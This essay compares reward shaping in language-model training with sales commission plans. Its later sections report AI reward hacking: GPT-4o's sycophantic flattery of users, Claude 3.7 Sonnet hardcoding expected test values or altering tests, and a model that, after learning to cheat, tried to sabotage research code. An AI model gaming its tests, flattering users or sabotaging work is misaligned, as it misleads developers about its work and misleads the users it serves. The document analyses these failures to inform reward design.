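Another remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), still sums the scores but removes a random selection of criteria at each training step. If the criteria have equal weight and each step keeps the same number of them, the average reward is still the full rubric's, so the policy that maximises expected reward doesn't change. Any benefit must then come from the training process, for example from the common practice of rescaling rewards within each batch. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training, which can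 change the best policy.

### Rescaling or bending the score

A developer can also keep the reward model and rescale or bend its score before training on it.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose

u = ln σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a response that is already good enough. This function is almost a straight line for scores well below r_ref and flattens out above it. Suppose the reward model implies that raters would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a KL penalty of weight 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. Training on u multiplies them by about 1.01. A reward model probably can't distinguish such good responses reliably, so the smaller change seems wiser.

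The same function helps when a developer adds several rewards together. As with grouped criteria, it stops excellent performance on one quality from fully making up for poor performance on another. Suppose response A beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while response B beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum. Adding the transformed scores corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for A and about 0.45 for B. If judgements of the two qualities are independent, each product is the probability that the response beats the reference on both.

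Wang and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless, varying the weight on the KL penalty. A separate evaluator model rated outputs from training on the transformed rewards higher than those from the raw rewards at every level of KL divergence. With the raw rewards, performance declined when the model moved far from the starting model.

Fu and colleagues compared more transformations by training Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, for one pass through a dataset. In this table, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores. The win rate is how often another language model preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for length, so 50% means no change.

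| Training reward | Kind | Limits on the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Raw score | None | 0.1% |
| (r − μ)/s | Linear rescaling | None | 0.03% |
| (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) | Linear rescaling | 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| r, clipped to between μ − s and μ + s | Bent | Move with μ and s | 0.0% |
| ln σ(r − r_ref) | Bent | No lower limit | 47.6% |
| σ(r − r_ref) | Bent | 0 and 1 | 70.8% |

The S-shaped reward in the last row did best and kept a high win rate through a second pass. But a linear rescaling came close behind, and clipping the score failed completely, so linear rewards were not consistently worse than nonlinear ones. Fixed limits seem to matter more. The upper limit on the clipped reward rises with μ as the model learns to earn higher scores. In another test, a fixed ceiling on the raw score reduced reward hacking.

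Fixed limits didn't always prevent reward hacking. An S-shaped curve that started almost flat and then rose abruptly still led to it later in training. Fu and colleagues recommend a curve that is steepest at the reference score, where training begins, and then flattens gradually.

Part of the benefit may come from smaller rewards, since shrinking every score acts like a larger KL penalty. Fu and colleagues used the same penalty weight, 0.005, for all of these rewards. In a separate experiment, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced reward hacking. A fair test of the reward's shape would compare each transformation at its own best penalty weight.

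They explain that the S-shaped reward helps partly because it keeps the critic stable. The critic is a second network that predicts future rewards during training, and large rewards make it unstable. The S-shaped reward helped less with an algorithm that has no separate critic, and with Qwen3-4B-Base, which didn't collapse even on the raw score. With Gemma2-9B, training on the raw score eventually cut the win rate to zero, while training on the S-shaped reward remained stable. The S-shaped reward did little to raise the peak win rate. Its main advantage is that it gives developers more time to stop training before performance declines.

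### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A developer can also lower the score of any response that looks unlike those the reward model handles well. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply this idea to best-of-n selection. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal features for a given response, using ordinary responses from the language model. The prediction error tends to be larger for unusual responses, so they select the response with the highest value of

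r̂ − λ · (prediction error)²,

where r̂ is the learned score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this pessimism, because it assumes that an unfamiliar response is worse than it looks.

Their language model answered questions with known solutions, so the true reward was whether an answer was correct. They tried up to 512 responses per question. Each cell gives the percentage correct at the best n, followed by the percentage at n = 512:

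| Test | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| Other reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Adding the penalty greatly reduces the decline but doesn't remove it. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and selecting the most familiar response works best. The reward model is apparently so unreliable on these tests that using it makes the results worse.

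Familiarity is only a rough guide to correctness. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting. The same penalty could hurt performance on tasks that need unusual answers.

A simpler second network worked better. Larger versions predicted the features more accurately, but they did so for unusual responses too, which made their errors less useful as a warning. The features also had to come from the trained reward model. When Yu and colleagues used features from a random network, accuracy at n = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features in the same experiment.

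They also analyse a simplified case in which the true reward is linear. Under fairly strong assumptions, the advantage of pessimistic selection over ordinary best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(ln n). As n increases, the share of the best possible reward that pessimistic selection misses approaches zero.

A small example shows how a linear reward can fail in this way. Suppose each response has two features, a and b, and the true reward is a. The raters compared only responses with the same b, so their choices give no information about the weight of b, and the learned reward happens to be a + b. If a and b are independent and normally distributed in new responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of any gain in the learned reward comes from b. Among 16 responses, the one with the highest learned reward has a true reward of about 1.2 on average, compared with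 1.8 for the one with the highest true reward. With 512 responses, the figures are about 2.2 and 3.0, so the loss, calculated before rounding, grows from about 0.5 to 0.9.

This example shows that optimisation can be unsafe even when both rewards are linear and no feature is missing. Subtracting a multiple of b² would keep the selection close to values of b that the raters had seen. If there were only a few named features, a developer could notice that b never varied in the comparisons and collect some in which it did, but with thousands of learned features they would need an indirect warning, such as the second network's prediction error.

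## What firms and AI developers have seen in practice

Firms have long paid sales staff by formula, and the formulas are rarely linear. *Bonuses Versus Commissions* (Kishore, Rao and colleagues, 2013) cites Joseph and Kalwani's 1998 survey, in which 95% of Fortune 500 companies used sales plans with a quota. A quota is a level of sales that staff must reach before some or all of their incentive pay begins. Firms therefore have plenty of experience with how people respond when pay jumps or starts rising at a different rate at a threshold.

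### Moving a deal to a better-paid quarter

Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, describes the usual commission plan in enterprise software, where a single sale can take years. A salesperson earns a low commission rate on sales up to the quota, a higher rate beyond it, and a much higher rate well beyond it.

Suppose a commission plan pays 5% of the first $1 million sold in a quarter and 15% of anything above that. A salesperson has one customer willing to pay $1 million now and another willing to pay $1 million next quarter. A 20% discount would persuade the second customer to sign now.

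| What the salesperson does | Pay under this plan | Pay at a flat 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Closes one deal in each quarter | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Closes both now, the second at a discount | $170,000 | $108,000 |

Under the accelerating plan, the salesperson gains $70,000 by bringing the second deal forward. The firm pays that extra commission and loses $200,000 in revenue. Under a flat rate, the discount costs the salesperson $12,000. Since α(x + y) = αx + αy, a flat rate pays the same commission on the same total sales however they are split across quarters, so the salesperson gains nothing by giving up revenue to move them.

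*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) found this behaviour at a leading software vendor with an accelerating plan. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would earn them more, and the mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. According to Kwak, the data covered 412 salespeople and close to 8,000 deals over seven years, averaging around $350,000 per deal. For each deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have gained or lost by closing it a quarter earlier or later, then estimated how discounts varied with that incentive.

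The 6% to 8% is the cost of the mispricing, not the plan's net effect, since the plan may also make people work harder. Larkin suggests that the plan attracts overconfident salespeople, who work toward top rates that few of them will reach. Kwak guesses that firms keep such plans mainly because experienced staff would see any replacement as a pay cut.

A reader of Kwak's article with 25 years in the industry blamed managers instead, saying they approve the large discounts and press staff to close deals by the end of the quarter. Pressure from managers could explain why discounts bunch then, but it is harder to see why that pressure would vary with each salesperson's own commission. Outside software, manufacturers' sales also tend to be higher at the end of the fiscal year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle.

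### Whether commissions stopped the gaming

Kishore and colleagues come closest to testing this. They persuaded a large pharmaceutical firm in an emerging economy to change how it paid staff in 458 sales territories. Until October 2008, staff earned a lump-sum bonus if their territory met its quarterly quota. After that, they earned 8.33% of sales above a new quota, set at 70% of the old one. The old bonus was 2.5% of the old quota, so staff whose territory sold exactly that quota earned the same under both plans (8.33% × 30% = 2.5%).

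The test for gaming is whether an unusual last month of the quarter goes with an opposite movement in the next month. If staff merely relax, sales dip and then return to normal. If they hold orders back, the dip turns into a spike. The percentages below are converted from the paper's estimates:

| Territory's position before the last month | Plan | Change in last month | Change in following month |
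|---|---|---|---|
| Quota already met | Bonus | −34% | +36% |
| Quota already met | Commission | +32% | +5% |
| Less than a third of the way to quota | Bonus | −27% | +18% |
| Less than a third of the way to quota | Commission | −17% | +8% |

Under the bonus plan, territories pushed orders into the next quarter if they had already met their quota or had little hope of meeting it. Under commissions, the evidence of gaming was weak. Kishore and colleagues expected territories above the quota to pull orders forward, which should have caused a dip the following month, but they found none.

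The new plan wasn't fully linear, because it paid nothing below the new quota. Salespeople in territories far below that quota still had a reason to save orders for later. The 8% in the last row of the table suggests that some did, though it is not statistically significant. In this study, then, replacing a jump in pay with a bend removed most of the gaming. Paying commission from the first sale would presumably remove the rest.

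The paper also estimates that the change raised sales per person by about 24%, but this estimate warrants more caution. The firm changed the plan in every territory at once, partly so that staff wouldn't react to being in an experiment, so there was no comparison group, and the market was growing. Average sales per person rose by only about 10% before statistical adjustment, and the adjusted estimates range from 22% to 58% depending on the controls. The lack of a comparison group is less of a problem for the evidence on timing, which compares months within each plan.

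Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair helped a contact lens manufacturer drop its quotas at the start of 2009. Rigoglioso (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, reports a before-and-after comparison in which revenue rose by 9%, or about $1 million a month.

Quotas don't always lead to gaming. Kishore and colleagues mention earlier research on office equipment which found that salespeople didn't shift the timing of orders, probably because long negotiations and large sums made the orders hard to move. The salespeople in Kishore and colleagues' own study dealt with small pharmacies and had some freedom over price and credit.

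### What a straight line didn't fix

The pharmaceutical firm wanted its staff to visit doctors as well as pharmacies. Visits to pharmacies quickly led to orders, while visits to doctors built loyalty, and any sales that resulted came later and couldn't be traced by the firm. After the firm switched to commissions, average daily visits to doctors fell from 10.08 to 7.93, and visits to pharmacies rose from 4.92 to 6.74.

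The difference was largest once a territory had met its quota. Under the bonus plan, further orders then earned nothing, so staff made more unpaid visits to doctors, 12.98 a day, up from 8.02. Under commissions, visits fell from 8.50 a day to 6.86 because every further order still earned money. A pay formula with a range where pay doesn't rise with sales can therefore protect unpaid work. Kishore and colleagues suggest this is one reason so many firms keep lump-sum bonuses.

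Before 2007, some bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, earned a fixed wage and others earned an amount per passenger, which is linear pay with no quota. Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz (2015), in *The War for the Fare*, compared the two on similar routes. Passengers waited 13% less when drivers were paid per passenger, because buses bunched together less, but there were 67% more accidents per kilometre. Pay was linear in passengers carried, but the city presumably cared about injuries too. Unlike the sales studies, this one observed both kinds of pay over the same period, although different kinds of drivers may have chosen each system.

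Linear pay also doesn't stop staff from faking the measurement. In *How Salespeople Game the System*, Gardner, Wong and Butler (2025) list eight common kinds of gaming, including holding back sales, falsifying data and inventing customers, based partly on interviews in several industries. A flat commission rate removes much of the reason to hold back sales, but staff can still earn commission on invented customers. Carroll's guarantee assumes that the firm pays a share of what it actually values, and none of these payment formulas quite does that.

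### Vague and complicated pay

In all these cases the agent games the contract, whereas the theorem on ambiguous contracts is about a principal that exploits a cautious agent. A commission that ended every timing game therefore wouldn't be evidence for or against the theorem. The relevant evidence would come from employers that are vague on purpose. Little such field evidence seems to exist, but some experiments have tested how people respond to unclear pay.

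Cooper and Johnson (2026), in *Ambiguity in performance pay*, offered people contracts for a real task and left some contracts unclear about how performance would affect pay. Even modest ambiguity made people less likely to choose the task and complete it. People performed better under clear piece rates than under fixed wages, mainly because those with higher ability were more likely to accept piece rates. This advantage disappeared when the pay was ambiguous because higher-ability people were then no more likely to accept than others.

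One would expect lower acceptance from people who assume the worst. Ambiguity still hurt the employer in this experiment, but that doesn't contradict the theorem. In the theorem, the principal chooses the set of contracts so that every rival action looks bad under at least one of them. General vagueness makes all the actions look worse, including the one the employer wants.

*Ambiguous Sticks and Carrots*, an experiment on bonuses and penalties, gives a reason to doubt that people are consistently cautious. Employees did not know how much a given performance would pay. More ambiguity led to less effort under penalty contracts, which the paper attributes to optimism. A max-min employee would instead expect the harshest penalty and, if anything, work harder to avoid it.

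An employer may also gain from a pay scheme that is clearly specified but hard to understand. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (*Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, 2023) found in field and laboratory experiments that complexity hid some features of an incentive scheme from workers. The workers put in more effort than fully rational ones would have, and efficiency improved.

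Linearity alone wouldn't stop a firm from profiting from its workers' confusion. The firm could pay a share of each sale but calculate that share by a formula few employees can follow. Every possible contract would still be linear, so the firm couldn't profit from its workers' caution. The theorem doesn't describe the protection that workers get from a contract they can understand.

### OpenAI's weighted sum of rules

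AI developers' accounts of their own training are weaker evidence than most of these studies. Companies choose what to disclose, often change several things between versions, and rarely train a comparison model without the change in question. Their accounts can show that a problem occurred in real training, but usually not how common it is or which change caused it.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, are a partial exception because they trained several models for comparison. They worked at OpenAI and wanted a chatbot that would refuse harmful requests politely without refusing harmless ones. They broke this goal into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a response contains a short apology or judgmental language. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a response. The total reward was

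R_total = R_rm + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R_rm is the score of a reward model fitted to comparisons of helpfulness, the φᵢ are features calculated from the grader's probabilities, and the wᵢ are fitted weights. There were 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the right response was to comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

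The rules are less linear than the formula suggests. Some features are the probability that a response belongs to a class, such as "ideal". Mu and colleagues calculated these by multiplying the probabilities of several statements about the response and then rescaling. If a response has a 90% chance of being a clear refusal but only a 10% chance of being free of judgmental language, the product is 9%. This works much like the grouped criteria in the rubric experiments, since doing well on everything else can't offset one failing.

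Researchers on the team then rated responses without knowing which model had written them:

| Data or reward used for safety | Responses without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Weighted rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The paper ranks the rules first because they score best on a measure that weights the two columns equally. A developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal might prefer the human comparisons.

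The model trained on human comparisons did far worse at first. It refused every acceptable request in the test set because the comparisons had too few examples in which refusing such a request was rated low. Mu and colleagues had to fix the data and retrain. With written rules, they could state directly that refusing those requests was wrong.

The models differed in more than the form of the reward. The rules came with ideal responses, which the model learned to imitate before reinforcement learning. In a test on smaller models, training on those responses without the rules moderately improved safety, though less than the full method did. The rules also depended on a capable grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly about 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%.

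Adding the rules to an ordinary reward model creates another weakness, because a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh them. The rules' features are probabilities, so the rules can add or subtract only a limited amount, whereas the reward model's helpfulness score usually has no fixed limit. Suppose that score is 3 for a harmful answer and 1 for a polite refusal. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights so that better responses would win by at least one point, so the rules would have to give the refusal 3 points more than the harmful answer. If training then produces a harmful answer with the same features but a helpfulness score of 5, that answer beats the refusal by one point.

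### Why DeepSeek used rules for reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and used no neural reward models in its reasoning training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, trained on the equally weighted sum of two rewards. The model earned one for a correct answer, which a program checked against the known solution or, for code, by running tests. It earned the other for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

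The developers gave two reasons for avoiding neural reward models. They had observed that such models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. This is the judgement of experienced developers, but they present it as an observation, not as the result of a controlled comparison.

The weights in this sum probably mattered little, because a response can easily be both correct and properly formatted. The overall scale of the reward had no effect, because the training algorithm sampled 16 answers to each question, subtracted their average reward and divided by the standard deviation. If all 16 have the right format and four are correct, the correct ones get about 1.73 and the others about −0.58, however many points a correct answer earns. In the simpler penalised objective, doubling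 the reward was equivalent to halving the penalty.

The weights a reward gives to different aims matter when those aims conflict. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the next model, R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read. No answer-checking program could have settled this tradeoff, and they accepted the loss because people preferred the result.

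DeepSeek still added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety in R1's final stage of training, because no program can check whether an essay is good. Guo and colleagues used them only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Over the whole stage, R1's score on the user-preference benchmark ArenaHard rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its score on the mathematics competition hardly changed.

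That is weaker evidence than it seems for optimising a learned reward briefly and then stopping. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on judgements that another of its models made using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the benchmark was unusually close to the proxy. The stage also included more reasoning training, so it is hard to say how much the 400 steps contributed.

DeepSeek's experience supports rewards that measure what the developer wants more than it supports linear rewards. In mathematics, a correct answer is close to what the developer wants. For writing, Guo and colleagues say a dependable reward is hard to construct. A model could satisfy a weighted sum of simple rules about prose just as easily without writing well.

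### An extra signal that tipped the balance

OpenAI had trouble with a combined reward in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

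For example, suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 2 points and a flattering one 1, while user ratings give them 0 and 1.5. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, the candid answer wins 2 to 1.75. At a weight of 0.8, the flattering answer wins 2.2 to 2, even though the primary reward still correctly favors the candid one.

The problem may lie in what the reward measured as well as in its weights. A thumbs-up measures whether the user liked an answer, which differs from whether the answer helped. Pan and colleagues would call an error in the weights misweighting and an error in what is measured ontological, and a developer can't easily tell the two apart from the finished model. OpenAI had also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations, and it said what it believed the cause was without claiming to have isolated it. The episode still shows that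 a reward can go wrong when a developer adds a signal that is useful by itself.

### Tests that a model can pass without doing the work

Rewards based on automatic checks can also fail. For programming tasks, the simplest reward is 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) reported that the model sometimes wrote code that returned the expected test values instead of solving the general problem, or changed the tests to match its code. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

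MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied the problem more deliberately in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, such as by trying to sabotage research code. Because they chose tasks they knew were vulnerable, the experiment shows what can happen when cheating succeeds but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary training.

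In contract terms, a pass-or-fail reward is a bonus for reaching a threshold. A developer could make it linear by rewarding the share of tests passed. That would give partial solutions partial credit, but a model that can tamper with the tests would get the maximum reward under either rule. A linear reward could also make cheating easier to learn, because the model would get some reward for returning the expected value for a single test, rather than none until it passes every test.
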